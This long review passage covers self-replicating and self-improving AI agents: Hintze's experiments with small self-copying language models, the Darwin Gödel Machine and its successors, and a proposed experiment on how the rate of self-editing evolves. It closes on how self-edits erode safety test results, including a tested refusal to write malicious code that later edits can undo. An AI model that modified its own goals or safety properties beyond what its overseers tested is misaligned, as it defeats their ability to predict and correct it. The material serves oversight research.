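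Overseers could change this result by withdrawing computing power from versions whose goals have changed. In the example, they would have to catch about three quarters of these changes in every generation to cancel the incautious lineage's advantage. Cautious agents also do better once large improvements run out. A single system with no rivals could determine how much it changes by its own choice.

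Agents can more easily remain cautious about changing their goals if they can still change their methods freely. An agent that edits its tools freely but checks every change to its goals might lose only 0.1 per cent of its growth per generation to the checks. A rival that skipped them would need about 4,600 generations to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half. How long agents can preserve their goals under competition therefore depends largely on how little growth they lose by keeping those goals separate from everything else they want to improve.

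All of this assumes that agents have stable goals. If an agent's aims come from whatever instructions it currently holds, it has no lasting standard for rejecting an edit that changes them, and neither Omohundro's fourth step nor Salib's argument gives it a reason to hold back. Omohundro expects inconsistent agents to become more consistent because inconsistency wastes resources. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever. But competition removes only the inconsistencies that rivals exploit, and agents may hold contradictory long-term aims for many generations without losing any computing power. Without stable goals, they would have no goal-related reason to delay an edit, so they might be the first to change themselves quickly.

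## Experiments with language models that copy and change themselves

When an agent has no lasting goals, only selection and chance can determine how much it changes. Hintze studied their effects on small language models that produce their own offspring. These models had about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters (weights), the numbers that training adjusts. Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model, helped write the ancestors and ran the experiments, and Hintze checked its work.

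In the basic design, a model's genome is a short program that the model writes out from memory, one character at a time. A sealed environment runs the written program, which builds a new model and trains it to write the same text. Each character is a random draw from the model's predictions, so a model that has memorized its genome badly makes more copying errors, which are the mutations. The environment fixes how random the draws are, so a model can lower its mutation rate only by memorizing better.

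Over three generations descended from the simplest ancestor, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies. The other 17 had errors in code that the computer runs, and none of them could reproduce. When Hintze added text that the computer ignores, one model made a harmless error in that text, and all 20 of its children inherited it.

### Selection for exact copies

To see whether selection could improve copying, Hintze started a population of 100 models with a deliberately poor copier. Its training settings depended on 48 short lines that a mutation could damage without breaking the program. Each model could use 40 trillion arithmetic operations. It used some to train itself and the rest to produce offspring, which took one trillion each. The environment then drew the next 100 models at random from all the offspring, including those that did not work.

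Over 16 generations, the average share of exact copies among a model's offspring rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. If errors occur independently, this means the average number of errors per copy fell about 35-fold, from about 2.9 to 0.08. Two mutations account for the change. One made the network slightly larger, and the other made it learn faster. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both.

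| Model | Operations used to train it (trillions) | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| With the larger network | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| With faster learning as well | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The larger network used more of the budget, so the model produced three fewer offspring, but six times as many were exact copies.

Selection favored a lower mutation rate because most mutations were fatal. A model that copied itself badly lost working offspring in the same generation, so a model that copied itself more accurately gained a large advantage at once. In bacteria with a high mutation rate, harmful mutations can take many generations to build up. High mutation rates also had few beneficial mutations to spread with, since the models had no task except copying.

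The most likely alternative was extinction. The ancestor left only about 24 × 0.055, or 1.3, exact copies on average, and 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked in generations 1 to 3.

An earlier population died out because Hintze chose parents by how little computation they used, whether or not their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained, and so could not copy itself properly, filled 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population ended in generation 18. Selection can therefore raise an error rate to a fatal level without hitchhiking, if it favors using less computation even when that makes copying worse.

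### Populations that switched mutation off

Hintze also tested models that inherit their parent's weights directly. Each model's weights produce the text of a program that copies the weights and changes a few at random. Errors in the text affect how the model performs and how it builds its child, but the child inherits only the weights.

Mutation could help these models reproduce. Their text included a controller for a simple game in which an agent must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The ancestor succeeded in 40 of 80 trials. Each further success raised a model's expected number of children by 20 per cent, but a model whose program failed to run had none.

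Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Each model had 10,761 weights.

| Chance that a given weight changes | Weights changed per copy | Children with no changed weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 72% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 97% |

At every rate, the working models improved a little and then stalled, at an average of about 46 to 48 successes. The share of models that worked fell, and fell faster at higher rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection could remove them. Program code made up about 70 per cent of the text, so most mutations that altered the text altered the code.

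Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate survived because they stopped mutating. For 20 generations in a row, every child had exactly the same weights as its parent. The inherited number that set the mutation rate was still intact, but nearly all the working models made the same small error in the line that carries out the mutations, so the computer ignored the rest of it. All 12 populations developed this error independently.

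Non-mutators won because none of their children carried a new fatal mutation. If mutation kills one child in six, a non-mutator multiplies 20 per cent faster than its mutating relatives, the same advantage as one more success in the game. Its descendants would grow from one model in 100 to half the population in about 25 generations. The mutating models gained only six to eight successes on average in a whole run, so they would rarely improve in time to stop the non-mutators from taking over. Clune and colleagues' non-mutating programs beat their rivals in the same way.

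Mutation was probably easiest to switch off at the highest rate because the error that disables it arose more often there and brought a larger benefit. At the lowest rate, 97 per cent of children already had unchanged weights, so a non-mutator could gain an advantage of only about 3 per cent.

In software, random damage can bias the rate of change downward, rather than upward as Gerrish and Sniegowski expect. A computer copies files perfectly unless a program adds changes, so damage to the part that adds them lowers the rate, and a single error can reduce it to zero.

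Hintze then tried to prevent this outcome by giving a fitness of zero to every child identical to its parent. This rule removed the advantage of exact copying but did not make mutations less harmful, and all 80 populations tested, 20 at each rate, died out. Some accumulated too many harmful mutations, and others produced too few children that differed from their parents. At the lowest rate, only about three children in 100 differ, and in about 4 per cent of generations none do, so a population would last only about 25 generations on average even if every mutation were harmless.

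### Changing only the controller

A single lineage solved the same game in 107 steps by varying mainly its controller. Hintze again used a genome made of text, in which the controller was a string of 64 letters out of 3,495 characters. Before training a new model, the program made eight versions of the genome and randomly replaced about one in 16 controller letters in each. The model's predictions therefore became uncertain for the controller but stayed certain for everything else, and its offspring differed from it in about four controller letters.

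At each step, Hintze's procedure scored the controllers of 20 offspring and continued with the best offspring that could itself reproduce, always discarding the parent. The ancestor succeeded in 47.5 per cent of trials. The lineage reached 80 per cent by step 8, which is better than any controller without memory can do, and 100 per cent at step 107. The run took 1.25 hours on one graphics processor. Progress was about as fast in 30 simulated lineages where an ordinary program mutated the controller instead of the language model.

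Confining the changes to the controller let the model search widely without breaking its ability to reproduce. On average, 16 of its 20 offspring were identical to it outside the controller. If about four changes had fallen at random across the whole genome, fewer than one offspring in ten would have had a changed controller letter, and most of the changes would have affected code or training settings. An error rate of one character in 16 across the whole genome would have caused more than 200 changes outside the controller in every copy. Highly mutable surface genes similarly let some bacteria vary without damaging the genes they need to reproduce.

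The lineage sampled about 2,100 offspring in all, while a population with inherited weights could produce 500,000 in 5,000 generations, so more attempts cannot explain the lineage's success. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of where change occurs, because the two designs also differed in how they encoded the controller and selected parents. Keeping the best of 20 offspring makes failed changes almost harmless, much as judging a mutation rate by its best result did in Kumar and colleagues' algorithm.

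### What drifted when selection ignored it

Selection in this lineage acted only on the controller's score, and other parts of the genome deteriorated. At step 2, a mutation made training run longer than necessary, which doubled the computation needed to make a copy. At step 97, a copying error damaged the part that varies the controller, leaving that part unable to write three of the 12 possible letters. The controller still became perfect ten steps later, so the score did not penalize the damage. The missing letters might have mattered on a harder task or after a change in the rules. A lineage's capacity for change can therefore shrink by accident, without selection for stability.

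Hintze followed two other lineages that carried text whose content did not affect their fitness, which depended on copying accurately and with little computation. One carried a short story. After 300 steps the story had lost its title and shrunk from 2,141 to 1,282 characters, and its meaning had moved steadily away from the original. The shortening helped the lineage, because a shorter genome takes less computation to copy. The lineage eventually cut the computation per copy more than 20,000-fold and in the process lost its attention layer, which lets a language model relate one part of a text to another.

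The other lineage carried 100 questions with their answers. In 300 steps, 26 of these lines changed, mostly in the wording of the question, and the number of questions the model answered correctly fell from 100 to 84. No beneficial mutation arose in this lineage, so unselected content can decay even while nothing else improves.

### How far the results reach

The falling mutation rates are convincing for the systems Hintze tested, especially since 12 populations disabled mutation independently. The success with the controller is weaker evidence because it comes from one lineage and an easy game. No replication had appeared by early December 2026.

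The main limitation of these results is how harmful the mutations are. Random changes to characters or weights break programs far more often than a capable model's tested edits would. If mutation killed one child in 100 instead of one in six, a non-mutator's advantage would fall from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent. Mutators would then have far more time to produce improvements before the non-mutator took over.

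Larger models would be a better test, but training each child takes a lot of computation. Hintze trained a new model on text generated by Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. After about two days on a rented processor, the child could copy its genome almost perfectly, but it had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Hintze estimates that 100 better copies would take four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. The smallest model to write a working genome of this kind had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B.

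A method that needs less computation would be to copy the weights exactly and then train the copy further on a collection of texts that it inherits and alters. Hintze did not test this. Such a lineage would not have to rebuild its knowledge in every generation, and its changes would come from learning rather than random damage.

### Other experiments in which the rate could change

Networks trained to do a useful task as well as copy themselves have also evolved lower mutation rates. Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, evolved 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. Each network learned to recognize handwritten digits and to copy its own 100-digit genome, and an inherited setting divided its training between the two tasks. The average number of copying errors fell from as many as 7 per genome to 0.04. Some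 variants that lowered the mutation rate by 1.8 to 13 per cent spread despite reducing accuracy at recognizing digits by up to 0.07 per cent.

One mutator in this population contributed to later progress without spreading. In generation 805, a mutation moved part of a network from copying to recognition. Recognition accuracy rose from 93 to 96 per cent, but copying errors rose from fewer than 0.02 per genome to 5.5, and only 6 per cent of offspring worked. One surviving offspring had six new mutations, which together restored accurate copying. Three reversed earlier changes, and the other three later spread through the whole population. The mutator could not spread with them because the same burst of mutations had removed it.

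*Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) found a less one-sided pattern in small networks that generate changes to their own weights and inherit their mutation rates. In one task, the networks balanced a pole on a cart, and the researchers reversed the cart's controls at generation 600 and restored them at generation 1,000. The networks in a population differed most from one another early in the run and soon after each switch. In a walking task that never changed, the differences shrank sharply after a breakthrough.

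This looks like a mutation rate that rises when there is more to gain, but the researchers measured the distance between networks, not the rate. A switch makes formerly successful networks fail, so selection may start keeping a more varied set of parents even if no network's mutation rate has changed. The design also protected variation, because each network in the pole task used the highest of several inherited rates and added a little noise even if all of them were zero. A single error therefore could not end change permanently, whereas one apparently did in Hintze's frozen populations.

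The closest experiment with larger language models is about recombination. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) followed three lineages of a model with 1.5 billion parameters for six generations. Each lineage learned a new skill per generation and could merge with another by averaging their trained additions. When lineages had to merge, accuracy fell from 65 to 27 per cent. When a lineage kept a merge only if it scored better than the unchanged parent, the share of rejected merges rose from 44 to 100 per cent. Final accuracy under this rule was 79 per cent, about the same as without merging.

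The lineages did not inherit different tendencies to merge, so the falling rate of merging was not an evolved trait. A test decided whether each merge went ahead, and a fixed rule that stopped all merging after the second generation worked equally well. Gilestro also found no support for the reduction principle as an explanation of the decline, since rejections rose over time whether or not the partners had new skills to offer. Accepted edits in a self-improvement loop could decline in the same way without any selection on an inherited rate.

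*Promptbreeder* (2023) uses a language model to rewrite prompts. The prompts evolve together with the instructions for rewriting them, which the model sometimes rewrites too. The system judges a new instruction by the quality of the prompt it produces. The method of change is therefore heritable, as a mutator must be, but a more successful instruction need not cause larger or more frequent changes. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes models that edit their own weights. Such edits could replace the blind mutations in Hintze's populations. No published experiment appears to have made such models compete while they inherit different tendencies to edit themselves.

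## Whether present self-improving agents meet the conditions for hitchhiking

Most of the changes in Hintze's small models were random errors, whereas a capable language model writes the changes in today's self-improving coding agents. A tendency to edit more can spread among these agents by hitchhiking only if the code that shapes the edits passes to the same descendants as the gains it produced, and if failed edits do the lineage little harm. If the system chooses parents by how well their descendants perform, it selects good editors directly, without any hitchhiking.

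### Whether the editing code stays with its gains

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which has tools for running commands and for viewing and editing files. The same agent solves test problems and rewrites its own code. At most steps, a separate reasoning model reads the record of a problem the parent agent failed to solve and proposes an improvement, which the parent makes in a copy of itself. The copy joins the archive of agents if it runs and can still edit code. In 80 steps, Zhang and colleagues raised the share of problems solved from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems from Python projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

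Linkage is complete for the part of the agent that carries out changes. If a version acquires a better editing tool, the tool helps it solve problems and make its next edit, and all its descendants inherit the tool. But the procedure that decides what to change is not in the inherited files, so no version can pass on an instruction to propose bolder changes. A mutator in this system would have to be something like a tool that makes larger edits possible or makes more edits work.

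Versions seem to inherit differences in how often their edits work. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) reanalysed the system's public logs, which include a control run where the first agent edited all later versions.

| Test set | Attempts that gave a working agent: agents edit themselves | Attempts that gave a working agent: first agent edits all |
|---|---|---|
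| SWE-bench | 49% | 33% |
| Polyglot | 75% | 23% |

When agents edited themselves on SWE-bench, the share of edits that produced a working agent rose from 43 per cent in the first half of the run to 55 per cent in the second. With about 40 attempts in each half, that rise could easily be chance. But across all 322 attempts, there is strong evidence that the first agent's edits succeeded less often as the agents it edited got better, and that self-editing avoided this decline.

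A lineage whose edits work more often leaves more possible parents. The loop's rule for picking parents partly offsets this advantage, because it gives each agent a weight proportional to

1 / [(1 + c) × (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5)))]

where s is the agent's score between 0 and 1 and c is the number of its working children. The first working child halves its parent's weight. If the child scores as well as the parent, however, it enters the archive with the parent's full original weight, so the lineage's total weight still rises by half.

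The same formula makes selection on scores very strong, which helps a mutator. For an agent that solves 20 per cent of 60 problems, solving one more raises its weight by about 17 per cent, and a gain of ten percentage points raises it 2.5-fold. For a benefit of 17 per cent and an archive of about 40 agents, the size reached by the end of the SWE-bench run, Wylie and colleagues' threshold implies that selection favours a mutator if more than about 13 per cent of its mutations are beneficial. Roughly half of the working edits, or about a quarter of all attempts, raised the measured score. The threshold comes from a theory of rare mutations in large populations, so it is only a rough guide here, but a shortage of improvements does not look like the obstacle to hitchhiking.

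Noisy scores and the short run are more serious obstacles. The loop scored each agent once, and He estimates the resulting error at up to about 3.3 percentage points, which can raise a weak agent's weight by more than a third. An editing habit can therefore spread because the agent that has it got a lucky score. A mutator would also have only 80 edits in which to arise, produce a gain and leave many descendants.

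In *Hyperagents*, the inherited program includes the meta agent, which decides what to change. The meta agent receives the location of the code, earlier test results, the number of steps left and an instruction to modify any part of the code. A version could rewrite its meta agent so that its descendants attempt larger changes, and they would inherit both the new instruction and any gains from it. The instruction and the gains would therefore be fully linked, and the instruction would act as an ordinary biological mutator does.

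An experiment in the same paper shows that editing skill can be inherited. The researchers started with agents that had evolved to predict whether conferences would accept papers and to design rewards for simulated robots. They transferred the agents' task-solving part, the meta agent, both or neither to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and then held the meta agent fixed for 50 steps.

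| Parts transferred from earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Task-solving part only | 10 |
| Meta agent only | 62 |
| Both | 63 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. The size of the gain is partly an artefact, because the agents initially scored zero for not producing output in the required format, and fixing that accounted for part of the improvement. The researchers also chose which agents to transfer by how much their descendants had improved. The result therefore shows that good editors exist and that their descendants inherit the ability, but not that the loop's own selection had favoured them. In a longer test of 200 steps, in which the meta agent could keep changing, transferred agents reached 64 per cent and fresh ones 61 per cent, not a significant difference. Given time, a fresh lineage can apparently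 acquire much of the same skill.

The transferred meta agents had learned to keep records of scores and notes on what had worked. One note recorded that an edit had gone too far. The resulting agent accepted 94 per cent of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52 per cent, from 61 per cent two versions earlier. The next edit included an instruction to reject borderline papers. Notes like this improve the quality of edits, and under Ferrare and Good's theory, selection should often favour quality over quantity. Such notes could make later edits more cautious as easily as bolder.

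The main experiments with both systems kept the underlying language model, the rule for picking parents and the tests fixed. The quality of an edit may depend largely on that shared model. If so, versions differ less in how they edit, and selection has less variation to act on.

### Gains that cross between lineages

Some newer systems weaken linkage by letting lineages learn from one another. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, Liu and colleagues add a kind of edit called cross-lineage hybridization. When an agent fails a problem that an agent from another lineage has solved, it studies the record of the successful attempt and adapts the useful behaviour to its own code. The agents exchange no code, and the resulting child belongs to the failing agent's lineage.

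Hybridization has an effect similar to recombination, except that the mutator keeps the gain it caused while rivals get the gain without the mutator. If a third of a rival lineage's edits are hybridizations, and each one copies the gain successfully, the rival catches up after three edits on average. The mutator's lineage has an advantage from its discovery only until then.

*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) goes further and bases each edit on evidence from the whole population. Before an agent edits itself, another model compares how all earlier versions handled the same problem and identifies which past edits helped. The motivation was a run of an earlier method in which the population as a whole solved nine more of 60 problems than its best single agent. Useful abilities had stayed in separate lineages, much as beneficial mutations do under clonal interference.

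Part of that gap must be luck, since a problem counts as solved by the population if any of its many agents solved it once. But Yan and colleagues' method reduced the gap by 30 per cent on SWE-bench and almost closed it on Polyglot, so at least some of the abilities could transfer between agents. As a system gets better at sharing discoveries, a lineage gains less from an editing habit that produces them.

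### What a failed edit costs

On SWE-bench, about half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's attempts produced no working agent. A population of cells that divide in two cannot grow if half the offspring die, but the Darwin Gödel Machine can discard broken copies because their parents stay in the archive. Fatal edits therefore add nothing to the mutation load, and edits that only lower the score add little, because later steps can start from a better version.

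Another control run lacked this protection. It had no archive, and every working child replaced its parent, even if the child scored worse. Its best score in 80 steps was 23 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the full system.

In He's logs, the average edit in the full system changed the score by only about one percentage point, though the effects of individual edits varied widely. To test whether selection alone could explain the rise, He simulated each run with edits whose effects averaged zero but varied as much as those of the real edits.

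| SWE-bench run | Best score observed | Median best score in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Agents edit themselves, with an archive | 50% | 51% |
| First agent edits all, with an archive | 39% | 44% |
| Agents edit themselves, no archive | 23% | 24% |

The agreement shows that an archive can turn edits with no average benefit into steady progress by keeping the good ones. It does not prove that the real edits were useless on average, because the simulations took their settings from the same runs.

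Variation helps in such a search. He estimates that the true effects of edits had a standard deviation of about 6.4 percentage points. If they are normally distributed around zero, the best of ten edits would gain about 10 points on average. With half the spread, it would gain only about 5. An archive could therefore favour bolder edits if their effects vary more without being worse on average, just as Kumar and colleagues' algorithm favours a mutation rate that occasionally produces an excellent candidate.

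However, ambitious edits may fail more often. The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes gave the agent an instruction, written by the system's designers, to change itself so that it stopped running out of room for long inputs. Of those attempts, 18 per cent produced a working agent that went on to the fuller tests, compared with 40 per cent of other attempts.

Each failure still uses computation. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests every new agent on a batch of problems, even if it fails the first nine. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that decides after each problem whether to test an existing agent further or create a new one. The successor needed 517 processor-hours for 800 problem attempts on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, though running tests in parallel also contributed to the saving. A loop that uses this much less computation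 per failure can go through more failures with the same total computation.

Tests also miss some of the damage. In He's logs, a typical edit let the agent solve about seven of the 58 problems that it had previously failed, and made it fail about six that it had previously solved. Some of these changes are noise, since an unchanged agent would not solve exactly the same problems twice. But a score that rises by one problem can hide several lost abilities, and descendants inherit the losses along with the gains. Abilities that no test problem needs can also decay unnoticed, as text that was not under selection did in Hintze's experiments.

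How much damage an edit does depends heavily on which parts of the agent it can change. In a separate experiment by He, a small language model revised its own written instructions after seeing a question it had failed. With the revised instructions, it correctly answered 28 per cent of the 37 questions it had previously got wrong but failed 31 per cent of the 143 it had got right, so accuracy fell by 19 percentage points. More than half of the newly wrong answers failed because of their form, often because the revision had rewritten the line that set the length and format of answers.

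A later experiment prevented the editor from changing that line. The same model then turned only 5 to 7 per cent of its correct answers into wrong ones, and revisions of sound instructions left accuracy almost unchanged. The experiments differed in other ways too, but the result fits the pattern in bacteria, where the genes for copying DNA change slowly while genes for surface structures vary.

Limiting the size of every edit seems to reduce the load less reliably than protecting a few critical parts. When He confined each edit to one section of the instructions, one model turned slightly fewer correct answers wrong and another turned more wrong. An agent that worked through a library of helper code also turned more wrong, yet it made its largest gains with smaller edits, partly because it had been told which helper was faulty.

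*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the damage from a failed edit at a finer scale. Its agent revises itself while it attacks a single practice target in computer security. An edit can change four parts of the agent. The system checks each part immediately and undoes only the changes that fail, so one fatal error does not discard the other three. By default a run lasts only three generations, too few for a mutator to spread.

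### Choosing parents by their descendants

A benchmark score measures how well an agent solves problems. If it also predicted how good the agent's descendants would become, selection on scores alone would favour good editors. Wang and colleagues tested this by correlating each agent's score with the best score among its descendants, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none. The Self-Improving Coding Agent in the table is an earlier loop that always builds on its best version so far. The first figure in each cell gives more weight to agents with more tests, and the figure in brackets counts all agents equally.

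| Predictor of the best descendant's score | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.44 (0.44) | 0.27 (0.27) |
| Agent's own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 (0.41) | 0.38 (0.36) |
| Descendants' pooled results, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 (0.51) | 0.63 (0.87) |

An agent's own score therefore accounts for at most about a fifth of the variation in how well its best descendant does. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues excluded the best descendant's whole branch from the pooled results. On SWE-bench, the advantage of pooling is much smaller when all agents are weighted equally.

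The correlations are low partly because the scores are noisy, and not only because solving problems differs from improving. If an agent solves four of ten problems, its score has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and noise of that size weakens any correlation. Pooling the results of many relatives reduces the noise, so the pooled score may predict better partly because it measures the family's problem-solving ability more accurately, rather than because it captures the family's ability to edit.

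The Huxley-Gödel Machine picks parents using the pooled figure, which is the share of tests passed by an agent and its descendants combined. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 problems and its three children solve 24 each, while agent B solves 25 and its three children solve 30 each. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be about 1.7 times as likely to pick A as B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gives A's family 42.5 per cent and B's 47.9 per cent. It then draws a plausible value for each family, allowing for uncertainty, and picks the agent whose family has the higher draw. If these were the only two candidates, it would pick B almost nine times in ten early in a run.

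Wang and colleagues make second-order selection deliberate by pooling the test results of an agent's existing descendants when choosing parents. An editing habit's effect on descendants then counts directly towards that choice, so the habit does not have to hitchhike on a gain. Harris's lineage exponent has a similar purpose but tracks the number of descendants over unlimited time.

Deliberately selecting good editors does not necessarily raise the rate of change. One lineage might make cautious edits and produce four children that each solve 45 per cent of problems, while another makes bold edits and produces three children that solve 35 per cent and one that solves 65 per cent. If every child takes the same number of tests, the bold lineage averages 42.5 per cent and scores below the cautious one. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, however, gives more tests to agents that are doing well. If the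 best bold child takes half of its lineage's tests, the bold lineage averages 50 per cent and scores higher. Whether larger edits spread can therefore depend on how the loop distributes its tests.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench problems, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 32. The difference on Polyglot was 3.4 percentage points. The saving in computation is clear, but a lead of two problems is weak evidence that choosing parents by their descendants produces better agents.

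Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that appears to have evolved a higher rate of change. As they read its code, it modifies itself several times in each step instead of once. An inherited change of this kind would be close to a true mutator. However, the excerpt they publish mostly writes messages about what the agent "would" do, such as installing a missing module, and does not carry out the repairs. They give no figures on whether the agent left more descendants than others, so it is an example of a possible mutator but not evidence that one spread.

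### How well agents aim their edits

The main argument that designed change differs from mutation is that its edits are aimed at known failures. We can test this with the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, because the loop usually picks at random which failed problem to base an edit on. If that failure shaped the edit, the child agent should solve the chosen problem more often than the other problems its parent had failed.

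The edits did not repair the chosen problem more often than chance would predict. Of the 145 edits that He could check, 12 (8.3 per cent) repaired it, and chance alone would have given about 16. The success rate for the other problems was 11.6 per cent. The test had about a nine-in-ten chance of detecting an advantage of eight percentage points, so a strong effect is unlikely. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück found in 1943 that mutations in bacteria arise whether or not they would help, and the edits look similar in this respect.

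The edits could still be useful, because an edit that helps with every failure equally counts as untargeted by this measure. The system's designers had asked for general improvements, and the agent that wrote the code saw only the proposal, not the failed problem. The models that proposed and wrote the edits date from 2024, and the models of late 2026 may target edits much better.

Language models can aim a revision at a particular failure when they see that failure. In He's first experiment with written instructions, the editor saw a failed question and its correct answer. Its revisions repaired that question 52 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 27 per cent for other failed questions. A stricter experiment compared revisions made after seeing the target question with revisions made after seeing a similar one. Seeing the target raised its repair rate by 20 percentage points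 in one small model and by 7 points in another, though the 7-point rise could have been chance.

Well-aimed changes did not always improve accuracy, as the 19-point loss shows. Accuracy improved mainly where many failures had one cause, such as a bad rounding rule that He had planted in the instructions. Removing that rule fixed many answers at once, which outweighed the accidental damage.

These results bear on a proof behind the Mendel Gödel Machine. Liu and colleagues show that comparing several attempts should lead to better edits than studying one failure, assuming the editor looks for the fault among the parts of the agent that the failed problem depends on. Such an editor should fix that problem more often than it fixes other problems, but there is no sign of this in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs.

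Which kind of mutator could succeed also depends on how well a lineage can target its edits. If edits produce useful changes more or less at random, a lineage gains by making more of them, and the bacterial theory applies fairly directly. But if a lineage can target its edits well, a few good ones may help more than many poor ones, and an instruction to diagnose failures carefully could outcompete an instruction to change more.

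*Predict Before You Modify* adds foresight about an edit's effects. Before each test, a forecasting program predicts which problems the edited agent will solve. If the predicted score is below the parent's, the agent gets one chance to revise the edit. The loop then tests the result regardless of the forecast. On held-out coding problems, agents from these runs gained 13 percentage points over the first agent, compared with 5 for agents from runs without forecasts. When both kinds of run used the same number of tokens (the units of text a language model processes), a measure of progress during the run was still about 11 per cent higher with forecasts.

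The forecasts improve the edits without changing how many the loop tests. They could also make edits more conservative, because the rule requires a revision whenever the expected score is low, even if the edit has a small chance of a large gain. Such edits may be especially useful in a loop that keeps an archive.

The agents periodically edit the forecasting program, and the loop adopts a new version only if it predicts later results better, so the program improves over time. But every lineage uses the same forecasting program. A lineage that improves it helps its rivals equally, so the improvement cannot help that lineage's other habits spread.

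### An experiment that could settle the question

The main papers on these systems don't appear to report how the size or frequency of edits changed across generations. The closest is He's comparison of working children in the two halves of a run, which measures how often edits succeed rather than how much they change. The logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* are public, so someone could count the lines and files each edit changed and compare the ancestors of the best agents with other agents.

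Such a count would have to be interpreted carefully, because a loop's rules can produce a trend by themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine allows the number of agents to grow roughly as the number of tests raised to the power 0.6. After 100 tests it creates about one new agent for every 10 further tests, and after 800 only about one for every 24. Edits therefore become rarer per test even if no agent's behaviour changes. A hyperagent also has access to the number of steps remaining, so it might edit more cautiously near the end of a run without any selection for caution.

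A direct test would make one aspect of the rate of self-change heritable and hold the rest constant. Each agent could carry a number, from 1 to 16, for how many separate changes it makes to a copy of itself before the copy is ready for testing. This number sets the size of its edits. Every agent starts at 4. A child usually inherits its parent's number, but occasionally the number doubles or halves, with equal probability, so that random errors do not push it either way. The agents cannot edit the number themselves. The experiment needs three groups of runs:

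- In the *inherited* group, the child's number comes from its parent, along with the parent's code.
- In the *shuffled* group, the child's code comes from its parent, but its number comes from a randomly chosen agent in the archive.
- In the *fixed* group, every agent in a run keeps the same number, and different runs use different numbers.

Shuffling the numbers among agents breaks the linkage between each number and the gains it helped to produce. Recombination also broke this linkage in Raynes and colleagues' yeast, but it exposed the yeast to extra harm, whereas shuffling changes nothing else that affects an agent's survival. The runs with a fixed number show which number produces the best agents. Researchers can then tell whether selection reaches that number or settles far below it, as it did in Clune and colleagues' digital organisms.

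All runs should get the same total number of tokens for editing and testing combined. If they got the same number of generations instead, agents that make 16 changes at a time would use more computation, which alone might explain their extra progress. All runs should also use the same language model, tests and rule for picking parents. Lineages should not see one another's records, and agents should not know how many steps remain.

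Because an archive never deletes its members, the average number across all of them would respond slowly. A better measure is the average among the agents that the loop picks as parents. Price's equation then separates the causes of any change. The covariance between an agent's number and its count of working children measures selection, and the average difference between parent and child measures bias in inheritance.

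| Cause | Inherited group | Shuffled group |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiking | The number rises while large gains remain | No consistent trend |
| Selection against harmful edits | The number falls | No consistent trend |
| Something other than linkage | The number rises or falls | The number moves the same way |

If hitchhiking is the cause, replacing the test problems halfway through a run should make the number rise again, because new problems make new large gains possible. In another group of runs, each agent could set its own number. If the number then changes within single lineages as soon as the problems are replaced, before selection can act, the agents are adjusting it by their own judgement.

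The experiment needs many repeats because chance will often change the number a lot in small archives. Experiments on bacterial mutators seemed to reveal a threshold partly because they used so few populations. If selection raises the number in three-quarters of runs, rather than the half expected by chance, researchers would need about 23 inherited runs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Wang and colleagues spent about $5,000 in total on their experiments with three methods, so a university laboratory should be able to afford dozens of runs with inexpensive models.

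## What a rising or falling rate would mean for prediction and oversight

A safety test measures one version of an agent, so every later edit makes the result a less reliable guide to the version in use. Suppose an agent refuses to write malicious code when researchers test it, and each edit it accepts afterwards has a 0.5 per cent chance of changing that. The chance that the result still holds after k edits is 0.995^k, which is about 90 per cent after 20 edits, 50 per cent after 138 and 37 per cent after 200. An agent that accepts one edit a day would reach the 50 per cent point in about four and a half months, and one that accepts ten a day would reach it in about two weeks. Larger edits would also shorten the time, because each one would be riskier.

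This calculation assumes that every edit carries the same risk, independently of the others. But risks may be correlated, because a lineage inherits its way of editing. Suppose half of all agents edit carefully, with a risk of 0.1 per cent per edit, and the other half carelessly, with a risk of 0.9 per cent. The average is still 0.5 per cent, but after 200 edits the result holds for 49 per cent of agents instead of 37 per cent. It holds for 82 per cent of the careful agents and 16 per cent of the careless ones, so an overseer who knows only the average could be badly wrong about a particular agent.

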